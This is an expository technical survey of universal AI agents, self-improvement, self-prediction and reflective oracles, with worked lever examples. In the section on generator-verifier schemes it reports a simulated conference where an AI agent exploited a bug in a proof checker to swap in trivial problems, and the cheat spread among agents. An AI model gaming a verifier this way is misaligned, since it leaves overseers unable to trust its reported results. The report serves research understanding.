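| AIXI with a utility function | Programs for the environment | Highest expected utility of the history | No |
| Knowledge-seeking agent | Programs for the environment | Most expected surprise or information | No |
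| Active inference | Hidden states that cause observations | Preferred observations and information | No |
| Ortega's imitator | Programs for whole interactions | What a randomly drawn program would do next | No |

All six agents send actions, receive percepts and use the history of both to choose what to do next, but only two require a reward signal. The interaction loop is therefore more basic to these models than reward, which is one of several ways to give an agent a goal.

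Reward still matters more to the theory than this count suggests. AIXI, Self-AIXI and AIQI all maximise it, and the previous section's results about optimality and exploration compare values, which are expected sums of reward. If a continuous utility function replaces reward, an optimal policy still exists, but the guarantees of learning to act well over time would need new proofs. Ortega's guarantee does not need reward because it measures agreement with a teacher.

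Each of these agents also needs a standard that the loop does not supply, whether a reward, a utility function, a preferred set of observations or someone else's example. The same change can count as an improvement by one standard and not by another. If a knowledge-seeking agent and AIXI both know they are in world A, a change that made them pull R more often would improve AIXI but make the knowledge-seeking agent neither better nor worse.

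## Four things called self-improvement

AI researchers call it "self-improvement" when an agent learns which lever gives more reward, and also when a program rewrites its own code. These are different processes, and a theorem about one may not apply to the other. The table lists four meanings of the term.

| Meaning | What changes | What stays fixed | What judges the change | Can it feed on itself? |
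|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning under a fixed rule | Beliefs about the environment | The rules for updating beliefs and choosing actions | Agreement with the percepts | Only through data, when better beliefs lead to more informative actions |
| Policy improvement | The policy | The method of estimating values and adjusting the policy | The agent's own value estimates | Yes, until no other action looks better |
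| Changing the learning rule | The rule that turns experience into new behaviour | The outer process that searches for rules | The performance of agents that learn by the rule | Only if the new rule also helps to find the next one |
| Rewriting the whole program | Any code, including the code that makes changes | Nothing in the program | A test that the program starts with | Yes |

Improvement is recursive if the thing that gets better includes the ability to make further improvements.

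### AIXI learns but does not change itself

AIXI improves only by learning under a fixed rule, because its predictions get better while its formula for choosing actions stays the same. AIXI has no room for policy improvement either. That process replaces an action with one of higher value, and AIXI already takes the action with the highest value in its mixture. (Self-AIXI, the subject of the next section, does improve a policy.)

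The word "self-optimising" can suggest more than this. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, applies it to a policy whose average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment $\nu$ of a class, as the agent's lifetime $m$ grows:

$$\tfrac{1}{m} V^{*}_{\nu}(m) - \tfrac{1}{m} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(m) \to 0$$

Here $V(m)$ is the expected total reward over $m$ steps, without discounting. The policy of trying R once and then keeping the better lever is self-optimising for worlds A and B. It loses nothing in A and 0.5 in B, and the average loss per step in B, $0.5/m$, shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. A programmer could write this policy in three lines of code that would never change.

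A Bayesian agent is self-optimising whenever some policy is. The proof of this theorem uses a bound on the agent's loss: in any one environment, the agent loses at most the other policy's average loss divided by that environment's prior weight. If an agent considers only A and B and gives A probability 1/17, trying R once loses $\tfrac{16}{17} \times 0.5$ on average, so the agent can lose at most 8 in world A, however long it lives. In that world, it stays with L and loses 0.5 per step if it lives for fewer than 16 steps, but tries R at once and loses nothing if it lives for more than 16. The theorem is about convergence of value and doesn't involve the agent's program.

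### Policy improvement and AlphaZero

*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) defines a policy improvement operator as a procedure that takes a policy $\pi$ and its exact action-values, and returns a policy $\pi'$ that is at least as good in every state $s$:

$$V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s)$$

The simplest such procedure picks the action with the highest action-value in each state. Suppose an agent in world A always pulls L, which is worth 0.5. Pulling R once and then returning to L is worth $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, so the improved policy pulls R. The same is true at every later step, so the improved policy keeps pulling R, which is worth 1.

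The guarantee depends on exact values. An agent that judges changes by its own estimates can make itself worse while those estimates show a gain. For example, an agent in world B that wrongly expected a reward of 1 from R would also calculate 0.55 and switch to R, and the value of its policy would fall from 0.5 to 0.

AlphaZero, the program that learned Go and chess from the results of its own games, repeats policy improvement on a large scale:

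1. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, together with an estimate of the final result.
2. A tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and visits the most promising moves most often.
3. The visit counts give an improved policy for that position, from which the program chooses its move.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its estimates towards the actual results.

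Researchers call the transfer from search to network distillation. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) writes it as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[D(\hat\pi, \pi_\theta)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\eta$ for the step size, $\hat\pi$ for the search's policy, and $D$ for a measure of how far the network's policy $\pi_\theta$ is from it. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.1 and the search gives it 0.6, training raises the network's probability for that move. The next search then starts from a better guess and can use the same computing time to look further along good lines.

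In this loop, the improved network makes the search better at finding further improvements. But the search procedure, the training rule and the layout of the network stay fixed, so AlphaZero does not change how it learns. Improvement stops if the search returns the policy the network already has. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that improvement also depends on the value estimates being accurate enough for the current policy. The results of finished games help correct those estimates, and the rules of the game determine the results, whatever the network predicts.

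### How one learner trains another

Meta-learning puts one learning process inside another. The inner process learns one task at a time. The outer process runs it on many tasks and adjusts it so that it learns better.

The levers can serve as a training task in which each episode starts in world A with probability 1/3 or world B with probability 2/3, and the learner isn't told which. The inner learner is a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of the episode so far. The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the network's weights to increase its return. Trying R once and then keeping the better lever earns about 0.633 on average, the most any policy can, so successful training produces a network that does this. Training may take thousands of episodes, after which the network can identify its world with one pull.

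*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* used this method on a larger task. A recurrent network uncovered tiles on a seven-by-seven board, earning 1 point for a red tile and losing 1 for a blue one. It earned 10 for the last red tile and lost 2 for choosing a tile it had already uncovered. At each step it received the board and its previous action and reward, so it could use its memory to adapt to a new board without changing its weights.

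Another method keeps a standard learning rule for the inner learner and trains only its starting weights. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* gives the objective as

$$\max_\theta \sum_w \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta'}}\left[\sum_t r_w(s_t)\right], \qquad \theta' = \theta + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t r_w(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

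Here $w$ is a task, $r_w$ its reward, and $\theta'$ the weights after one learning step of size $\alpha$ on that task. The outer loop evaluates the starting weights $\theta$ by how well the agent performs after this step. The agent learns faster on a new task, but it still uses the learning formula its designers wrote.

### A discovered learning rule

DiscoRL goes further and learns the formula, replacing the hand-written update rule with a neural network called the meta-network (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*, the web page for their *Nature* paper *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*).

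An ordinary algorithm such as DQN, which learned to play Atari games, moves its value estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. In DiscoRL, the meta-network produces the targets from the agent's actions, rewards and predictions. The designers gave some of these predictions no meaning, so that the meta-network can determine how they are used.

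The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. Many agents learn from it at once, each in its own environment. The outer loop calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' updates and, as a result, their later rewards. This gives the meta-gradient, the direction in which to adjust the meta-network.

Oh and colleagues trained a rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of games not used in training, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report results that beat or compete with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. The rule performed better as they added more varied and complex training environments, and it also worked for agents much larger than those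 used to discover it. Some of the predictions without a preset meaning came to carry information about large upcoming rewards and about how random the agent's own policy would be.

The tests on unseen games matter most because a flexible rule could have stored knowledge that helps only on its training games. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) still called it an open question whether a process for discovering such rules could find alternatives to basic concepts like value functions.

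*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that discovering Disco103 took 2,048 specialised processor cores 60 hours, and that Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps of play. Gaspard followed the same procedure with 225 million steps, on sixteen artificial games whose rules came from random neural networks. He then froze the resulting rule and used it to train new agents on six games designed by people. The table gives the average score of five agents for each rule, and higher is better in every row.

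| Game | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Gaspard's rule beat the untrained one on every game, so experience in random worlds improved the learning rule. But the improvement was unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of the rule's agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34.

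Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six games. These agents were small, read compact lists of numbers instead of images, and had 4 million steps to learn, so the comparison doesn't contradict the original results, but it does show that a discovered rule can lose its advantage when conditions change. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) also found that Disco103 did much worse than MAPPO, a hand-designed multi-agent algorithm, in a navigation task.

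DiscoRL changes a learning rule, but it does not improve recursively, because the discovered rule trains only the agents. People wrote the method for calculating the meta-gradients that train the meta-network. Once the designers freeze the rule, agents using it again learn under a fixed rule.

Another loop could train the outer loop, but the new loop would then be the fixed part. A program that can rewrite all its own code has no fixed top level. The Gödel machine is the standard model of such a program.

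When a system can edit its own code, someone or something still has to judge the edits. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could modify and test its own problem-solving rules. But according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules.

### Cases that are hard to classify

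**A chess program gets a faster computer.** This is none of the four kinds of self-improvement, though the program may win more games, because its code and learning rule are unchanged and someone else supplied the computer. Speed alone may also add little. If every position allows 35 moves, an exhaustive search needs 35 times as much computation to look one move further, so a computer a thousand times as fast would add about two moves. Genewein and colleagues attribute the large gains in such domains to more efficient search, for example through better estimates of which lines of play are worth following.

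**An agent acquires more hardware.** Suppose a trading program spends its profits on processors and trades better when it has more computing time. Buying processors is an ordinary action under its existing policy, so again the program itself doesn't change. But better trades pay for more processors, which improve its trading further. Runaway growth therefore doesn't require an agent to modify its own code. AIXI would gain nothing from more processors, since its definition already assumes unlimited computation.

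**A model trains its successor.** Whether this is self-improvement depends on what we count as the "self". The old model stays the same, and training the new one is an action it takes in the world. If we treat the series of models as one system, that system may be changing its learning rule or its whole program. It improves recursively only if each successor is also better at producing successors, which higher scores on other tasks would not establish. Labs and investors are increasingly organising around this loop, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

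Ren and colleagues describe a modern AI agent as a trained model plus a scaffold, which consists of its prompts, stored memory, tools and control logic. They count a lasting change to either part as self-improvement if the agent's own activity produced the signal for it. A chatbot that writes a tool and keeps it qualifies, but just using earlier messages in a conversation is not enough. This definition covers much of policy improvement as well as changes to code. AIXI fits it poorly because its history, though it lasts forever, is neither a set of trained weights nor a scaffold.

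### Can reinforcement learning produce designers of learning agents?

Alexander distinguishes updating oneself from designing an agent. Someone who reads a book becomes a different person in a sense, but has not designed a human being. To design an agent, a system has to write one in code, just as it would write a poem.

Alexander argues against concluding too quickly that reward is enough. People can design reinforcement learning agents, and an AGI should be able to do what people can do. Therefore, if reinforcement learning is a direct path to AGI, it must be able to produce agents that design reinforcement learning agents. Alexander does not claim that this is impossible, but he wants supporters to show that it is possible before they conclude that reward is enough.

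Testing abilities one at a time would never finish the job. Once an agent has learned chess, its supporters must show that an agent can design a chess learner, then that an agent can design a designer of chess learners, and so on. Alexander looks for a single environment that would reward good design in general:

1. The environment picks a random number $k$.
2. The agent uses $k$ keystrokes to write a child agent, with a proof that the child always produces an action.
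3. A function $f$ measures how good the child is.
4. The parent receives that measurement as its reward, or −1 if its answer was invalid.

Fixing $k$ keeps the parent from collecting reward faster by repeatedly producing a simple child. If a child worth 1 took 10 keystrokes and a child worth 2 took 100, the parent could earn five times as much per keystroke from the simple one. The proof is necessary because a faulty child might run forever and stall the measurement.

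The hard part is finding $f$. Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure is uncomputable, and a computable approximation might not capture what supporters mean by a powerful agent. An agent that does well on average across environments may also do poorly in the one it is actually in.

Alexander answers several objections, including that designing agents demands too much of a learner that must act in real time. He replies that AGI should include what people can achieve with a sabbatical year or a large research team, not only what they can do while facing a lion.

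Another objection is that evolution was reinforcement learning and has already produced designers of agents. Alexander responds that natural selection involves no rewards. The number of children would be a poor substitute for a reward, because a mutation might increase fertility for generations and then cause all the descendants to die in a heatwave.

A critic might also propose an environment that rewards the agent for typing the source code of one particular agent. Alexander says this would teach typing but require none of the ingenuity needed to design an agent.

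Rewarding an agent for typing *its own* code would be more interesting, but Alexander suspects that no environment can do this. Suppose an environment requires the agent to act differently from a program with the same code. If the agent knew its code, and knew that this code always produces an action, it could safely run the code and then choose a different action. That is impossible, because whatever the agent does is what its code does. Alexander calls this reasoning tentative. Programs that print their own source code are easy to write, so the difficulty is in what the agent can know about its code. It is less clear that this difficulty prevents an environment from rewarding the right keystrokes.

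The remaining objection is that reinforcement learning could be enough for AGI just by helping people build it, perhaps by designing better chips. Alexander accepts that it might help in this way, but says the path to AGI would no longer be direct. By the same reasoning, one could claim that a word processor is enough for AGI, since it also helps the people building it.

DiscoRL meets part of Alexander's challenge. An automated process guided by agents' rewards produced a competitive learning rule, but it used a meta-gradient to find the rule, rather than having an agent write it through a series of actions. *DiscoGen* (2026) comes closer to his environment. In its tasks, an AI system develops a reinforcement learning algorithm and receives scores on known and hidden games. Genewein and colleagues add that current systems already speed up AI research, for example by making coding faster.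 This makes automated design more plausible, but these systems did not learn from reward alone.

### Designs, data and cooperation

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of recursive improvement, by analogy with human evolution. *Genetic* improvement works through code and designs, including chip designs. *Memetic* improvement works through reusable data, such as proofs, software tools and records of reasoning. *Cooperative* improvement works through specialisation, which frees resources that a group can use to grow and specialise further. Their example is that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive.

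The two classifications group cases differently. The genetic route includes learned update rules and self-rewriting programs, but also better chips, which don't change an agent's program. AlphaZero is Genewein and colleagues' example of the memetic route, because it distils the results of search into the next network while its design stays fixed. A stored proof also belongs to the memetic route, whether an agent reads and uses it, which is learning under a fixed rule, or developers train the next model on it, which changes a policy.

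None of the four meanings covers cooperation, because the interaction loop describes a single agent. A group can improve by dividing its work differently, even if no member's program changes. Genewein and colleagues think that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial and that the groups' efficiency gains often come from working in parallel.

### Is all self-improvement reinforcement learning?

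*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a single scheme to describe all practical self-improving systems. A generator produces candidates, such as games, answers or changes to the system's weights. A verifier scores them. An updater uses the scores to change the system. Self-play, debate between models and training on human feedback all fit this description, and Chojecki concludes that "everything is reinforcement learning".

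The scheme is useful because it makes us ask where the scores come from. But the conclusion follows only if every kind of evaluation counts as a reward. Solomonoff's predictor also fits the scheme, since it considers programs, checks them against the data and drops those that fail, but it takes no actions and receives no reward. Ren and colleagues classify more narrowly. They place changes to a scaffold outside standard reinforcement learning because a new tool changes which actions are available. General reinforcement learning can still cover this case by treating the tool as part of the environment, so that the agent operates it with the same keystrokes as before.

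Chojecki measures improvement by a coefficient $\kappa$, the rate at which the system's score on a chosen set of tests rises. For a small update of size $\eta$, he approximates the expected gain as

$$\eta\,|\nabla F|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 N$$

where $F$ is the score, $\nabla F$ is its slope with respect to the system's parameters, and $N$ combines the noise from the generator and verifier with the curvature of the score. If $|\nabla F|^2$ is 4 and $N$ is 10, the gain is $4\eta - 5\eta^2$. Updates smaller than 0.8 help on average, and larger ones do harm.

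This result assumes that the updates already go roughly in the direction that raises the score, and that errors in generation and verification average out to zero. But verifiers can be wrong consistently in one direction. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Smaller updates would not have solved this, because the checker rewarded the wrong behaviour every time.

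## An agent that predicts itself and is part of its world

AIXI plans its entire future at every step, then discards the plan. AlphaZero wastes less of its planning, because its network learns to predict the moves its search will choose. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues applied the same idea to a universal agent, Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead of planning them.

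Self-AIXI uses two mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture environment $\xi$. The other, $\zeta$, is a weighted average of policies, which the agent treats as hypotheses about its own behaviour. After each action $a_t$, every policy $\pi$ gets a new weight:

$$\omega(\pi \mid h_{1:t}) = \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t})}$$

Policies that gave the action a high probability gain weight. Ortega's imitator must not learn from its own actions in this way, because it does whatever its programs would do. Self-AIXI can, because it uses $\zeta$ only to forecast its later actions and chooses the present one by its value:

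$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) := \arg\max_{a} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}, a)$$

Here $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. This formula contains a maximum only for the present step, whereas AIXI's also has one for every future step.

The highest action-value is never below the average of the action-values, so by the agent's own estimates each choice is at least as good as the behaviour it had predicted. The agent then adds the chosen action to its history and updates $\zeta$, so the next choice starts from a slightly better forecast. If $\zeta$ covers all computable policies, it can also learn that the agent keeps making such improvements and predict future ones.

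This is policy improvement, and the formula for $\pi_S$ never changes.

Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two.

### Exploring depends on the agent's forecast of itself

Suppose that world A has probability 1/3 and the agent is sure it will pull L from the next step onwards, whatever happens. Pulling R now is then worth

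$$0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.9 \times 0.5 \approx 0.483$$

Pulling L is worth 0.5, so the agent stays with L. Pulling R would reveal which world it is in, but the agent expects to ignore that information.

Now suppose the agent gives probability $q$ to a different forecast, in which it keeps pulling R if R pays and otherwise pulls L. In world A this would raise the value of the later steps from 0.5 to 1, which adds $0.9 \times \tfrac13 \times 0.5 \times q = 0.15q$ to the value of R. The agent therefore tries R if

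$$0.483 + 0.15q > 0.5$$

which holds whenever $q$ exceeds 1/9. When $q$ is 1, R is worth 0.633, the same as for AIXI.

Below the threshold, the agent is stuck pulling L. Under both forecasts it pulls L until R has paid, so each further pull fits them equally well and $q$ never changes. The pessimistic forecast is wrong. If R ever paid, the agent would know it was in world A, and it would pull R again because R would have the higher action-value. But the agent never reaches that situation, so the forecast is never corrected.

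### What the convergence proof assumes

Catt and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's value, both measured in the mixture environment, converges to zero. Self-AIXI would then also tend to stop exploring too early, as AIXI does.

One condition is that $\zeta$ gives some weight to the policy the agent actually follows. The agent's forecasts of its own actions then converge to the truth, and eventually it gains almost nothing by changing a single action.

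The stuck agent shows that this isn't enough. No single change would improve its predicted behaviour, yet it gets 0.5 when 0.633 is possible. Catt and colleagues therefore also assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Call the gap between the best value and the value of the predicted behaviour the shortfall. The expected shortfall after any action, including those the agent never takes, must be at most $1+\alpha$ times the shortfall on the agent's actual path, where $1+\alpha$ is less than $1/\gamma$. If a single change of action gains less than $\beta$, the total shortfall is then less than

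$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the assumption allows the shortfall after an untried action to be up to 11 per cent larger than on the path. In the lever example, the shortfall is 0.133 while the agent keeps pulling L. After a pull of R it would average $\tfrac13 \times 0.5 \times (1-q)$, or about $0.167(1-q)$. This is within the limit if and only if $q$ exceeds 1/9, so the assumption excludes exactly the case in which the agent gets stuck.

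Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic classes of environments. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) calls the condition "slightly unnatural" and points out that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. The lever example is exotic only in having just two policies.

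### AIQI predicts returns instead of worlds

AIQI, the model-free agent that Kim and Lee proposed, uses return-predictors as its hypotheses instead of environments. Each predictor gives a probability to every possible return after a given history and action. AIQI weighs the predictors by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected return.

An agent sees each percept straight after its action, but it can't calculate the return until later rewards arrive. AIQI therefore counts only the next $H$ rewards, and rounds the result down to a multiple of $1/M$ so that there are finitely many possible returns. It then writes past returns into its history at every $N$th step, where $N$ is at least $H$. Kim and Lee call this periodic augmentation.

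For example, let $H$ be 3 and $N$ be 5. To predict the return from step 21, AIQI uses a history that includes the returns from steps 1, 6, 11 and 16. The return from step 16 depends on the rewards at steps 16, 17 and 18, which the agent already knows. At step 22, the agent switches to another predictor, whose history includes the returns from steps 2, 7, 12 and 17. It cycles through $N$ such predictors.

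AIQI also explores. With probability $\tau$, it ignores its predictions and picks an action uniformly at random. Suppose it is in world A and has mostly pulled L. If a random pull of R gives a reward of 1 and the agent then goes back to L, the return is about 0.55, compared with 0.5 after a pull of L. Once AIQI has learned this, it starts to prefer R. As it pulls R more often, the returns after R rise towards 1. It can learn this without considering the hypothesis that it is in world A.

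### From accurate predictions to near-optimal behaviour

Kim and Lee proved that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, meaning its value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable value. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their conditions allow an agent that computes each return from 66 rewards, rounds it to thousandths, inserts a return every 104 steps, and acts at random once in a thousand steps.

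1. **Predictions become accurate on the agent's own path.** The true probabilities of the returns must be among the agent's hypotheses. Bayesian predictions then converge to them on the histories the agent produces.
2. **They also become accurate for plans the agent would not choose.** Every action has a probability of at least 1/2000 at each step, so every finite plan has some chance of happening. A large error about such a plan would show up as an error on the agent's own path. The proof applies this to plans up to 38 steps ahead, which is the difference between $N$ and $H$, because over that distance the predictor needs no return that is still unknown.
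3. **No single change of action gains much.** The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from its random actions. Rounding, ignoring distant rewards and acting at random together leave a possible gain of at most 0.006.
4. **Small gains at each step add up to a small total.** The shortfall at one step is at most the gain from a single change plus 0.9 times the expected shortfall at the next. Applying this 39 times gives at most $0.9^{39} + 0.006/(1-0.9)$, or about 0.076. The remaining prediction error shrinks until the total is below 0.1.

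The guarantee gives almost no information about speed. A particular plan of 39 actions may have a probability of only $2000^{-39}$, and with these settings the proof applies only once a measure of prediction error has fallen below about $10^{-129}$.

AIQI's randomness also exempts it from Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal. But it also means the agent never stops taking risks. If the first pull of R in world B permanently jams the machine, an agent with these settings will jam it after about 2,000 steps on average, even if it otherwise always prefers L.

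**Repairing Self-AIXI.** Kim and Lee's argument also works for Self-AIXI if the agent explores at random in the same way. Its predictions of itself and its environment then become accurate even for plans it hasn't tried, so the proof no longer has to assume that the agent is sensible off-policy. In the lever example, a stuck agent in world A eventually pulls R by chance, sees that it gives a reward and keeps pulling it. This version of Self-AIXI comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in the true environment, which AIXI may never do. The result still requires the agent's policy to be among its own hypotheses.

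### Learning from someone else's actions

Because AIXI is self-optimising, it can also learn from a history that another policy produced, if any policy can. AIQI doesn't have this property, because the returns it learns from such a history depend on the later actions that the other policy chose.

In one example task, each round has two steps. An agent that stays outside a room gets a reward of 0.5 at each step, for a total of 1. An agent that enters gets 0.5, then chooses between a good lever that gives 1 and a bad one that gives 0, so the best total is 1.5. A previous operator sometimes entered but pulled the bad lever nine times out of ten, so its total in those rounds averaged 0.6. If AIQI takes over with the operator's record, it predicts a total of 0.6 for entering and stays outside. An agent that had modelled the room would enter and pull the good lever.

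AIQI might correct this later by exploring, but it may need a long time to outweigh a long record of the operator's returns. Kim and Lee proved that such failures exist for every augmentation period and exploration rate, even when some other policy is self-optimising. The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include a broad class of simple predictors based on recent history. So AIQI and AIXI can perform equally well in the long run when they learn from their own actions, but still differ when they learn from recorded data.

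### The grain of truth

Self-AIXI and AIQI both need a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the process that generates its data. When an agent predicts itself, that process includes its own policy, which depends on the hypotheses.

The lever example shows this circularity. Suppose Self-AIXI considers only two policies for itself: always pull L, or pull L until R pays and then keep pulling R. If the second has a weight above 1/9, the agent pulls R at once. Both policies gave that action a probability of 0, so the rule for updating weights would divide by zero.

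The remedy here is to add a policy that starts with R and then keeps the better lever. In a richer class, each addition may change the agent's forecasts, which may change its policy and require another addition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the same regress for two players who predict each other. Adding one player's strategy to the other's list changes the other's best reply, which may then be missing from the first player's list. The agents need a class that already contains every best reply to the class itself.

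The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised this problem in game theory in 1993. They gave a small class of strategies that works for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy cooperates until a chosen step or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. After a defection, the other player will keep defecting, so the best reply is to defect too. Before that, the best reply is to cooperate up to some step, usually just before the other player is likely to defect. Every best reply is therefore in the class. For larger classes, later researchers mostly proved impossibility results.

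AIXI fails the condition if its world contains another AIXI. It considers every computable environment, but its own policy isn't computable, so none of the environments it considers contains an agent like itself. Its predictions are no longer guaranteed to converge. AIXI never has to predict its own actions, because it treats itself as outside the world, but this doesn't help when something inside the world is predicting AIXI or running the same policy.

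Including the agent's actions in its predictions isn't enough to solve the problem. In 2025 Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter studied joint AIXI, which uses one Solomonoff predictor to predict its actions and percepts together. Its hypotheses still don't include its own behaviour, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that it fails to learn certain adversarial sequences.

### Reflective oracles

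Self-prediction seems to lead to a contradiction. If a program queries a perfect predictor about which of two levers it will pull and then pulls the other one, any definite answer the predictor gives is wrong.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way round this in 2015 with reflective oracles. Like a halting oracle, a reflective oracle is an imaginary device, but it answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, such as "Is the probability that program $T$ pulls L greater than $p$?" The rules are:

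- If the probability is greater than $p$, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than $p$, it answers no.
- If the two are exactly equal, it may answer at random.

Now suppose the program queries the oracle about whether it will pull L with a probability greater than 1/2, then pulls R if the answer is yes and L if the answer is no. If the oracle answered yes 60 per cent of the time, the program would pull L with probability 0.4, so the rules would require the oracle to always answer no. But if it always answered no, the program would always pull L, and the answer should be yes. The oracle can be consistent only by answering yes half the time. The program then pulls L with a probability of exactly 1/2, and at that probability the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly.

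A program can use such questions to find a probability by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. Ten questions narrow the range to about 0.001. Some programs never produce an answer, and the oracle divides their missing probability among the possible outputs. Every program with access to the oracle therefore defines a proper policy, and a single list can include all these policies.

Wyeth and colleagues showed that this list contains all computable policies, a mixture over the whole list, and best replies to every reasonable set of beliefs about the list. It also contains a version of Self-AIXI that uses the same oracle and may break ties at random. This provides the grain of truth that Catt and colleagues had assumed. Kim and Lee's random exploration removes the need for the other assumption. With both changes, Self-AIXI is near-optimal in the long run without either assumption.

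Randomness at ties is essential in games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, because a predictable player can be beaten. Two Bayesian players who share an oracle learn to predict each other, and if they care mainly about the present round, they end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability. Well-known impossibility results don't apply here because they assume that a deterministic strategy can always replace a random one. In the oracle's class, some random policies have no deterministic substitute.

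The players don't need to know the game at the start, or even that other players exist. Wyeth and colleagues proved that when agents use Thompson sampling over environments with oracle access, the probability that they play nearly best responses to one another converges to 1.

These strategies are computable in the limit, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had shown in 2016.

### Prediction when only part of the world follows a rule

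A world that contains other agents may follow simple rules in some respects and none in others. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studied what a universal predictor can learn in that case. Take a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits can be anything. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this rule. They constructed a sequence whose odd bits depend on the predictor's own forecasts, so that it keeps giving too little probability to some even bits. (A rescaled version, whose probabilities add up to 1, does learn such rules.)

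The reflective predictor always learns the rule. Kusum proves this by constructing a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the odd ones. With an ordinary Solomonoff predictor, this hypothesis could lie outside the class it predicts, but a reflective predictor belongs to the class it predicts, as does any hypothesis that a program can compute from its forecasts. The predictor can therefore lose only a limited amount compared with this hypothesis, whoever chooses the odd bits. For a 20-bit rule, leaving aside a fixed constant, its forecasts for the even bits can be wrong by more than 0.5 at most about 28 times in the infinite sequence.

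Kusum also proved that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence, even one with no computable source. If it keeps giving a probability close to 70 per cent that the next bit is 1, about 70 per cent of those bits are 1. The result is only about prediction, so it doesn't show that an agent using these forecasts would act well.

### An agent inside the universe it predicts

Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world, so its own actions change its beliefs about its policy but not about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. The agent's hypotheses are whole universes, each of which specifies both what the agent does and how everything else responds. The agent updates a single set of weights on these hypotheses after every action and every percept.

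An action can then be evidence about other agents. Consider a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0. The agent thinks its opponent is an exact copy of itself with probability $s$, and otherwise cooperates half the time. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, the expected payoffs are

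$$\text{cooperate: } 3s + 1.5(1-s) \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } s + 3(1-s)$$

Cooperating is better if $s$ is greater than 3/7. An agent with separate models, such as Self-AIXI, takes the opponent's chance of cooperating as given, so defecting gives a higher expected reward whatever that chance is.

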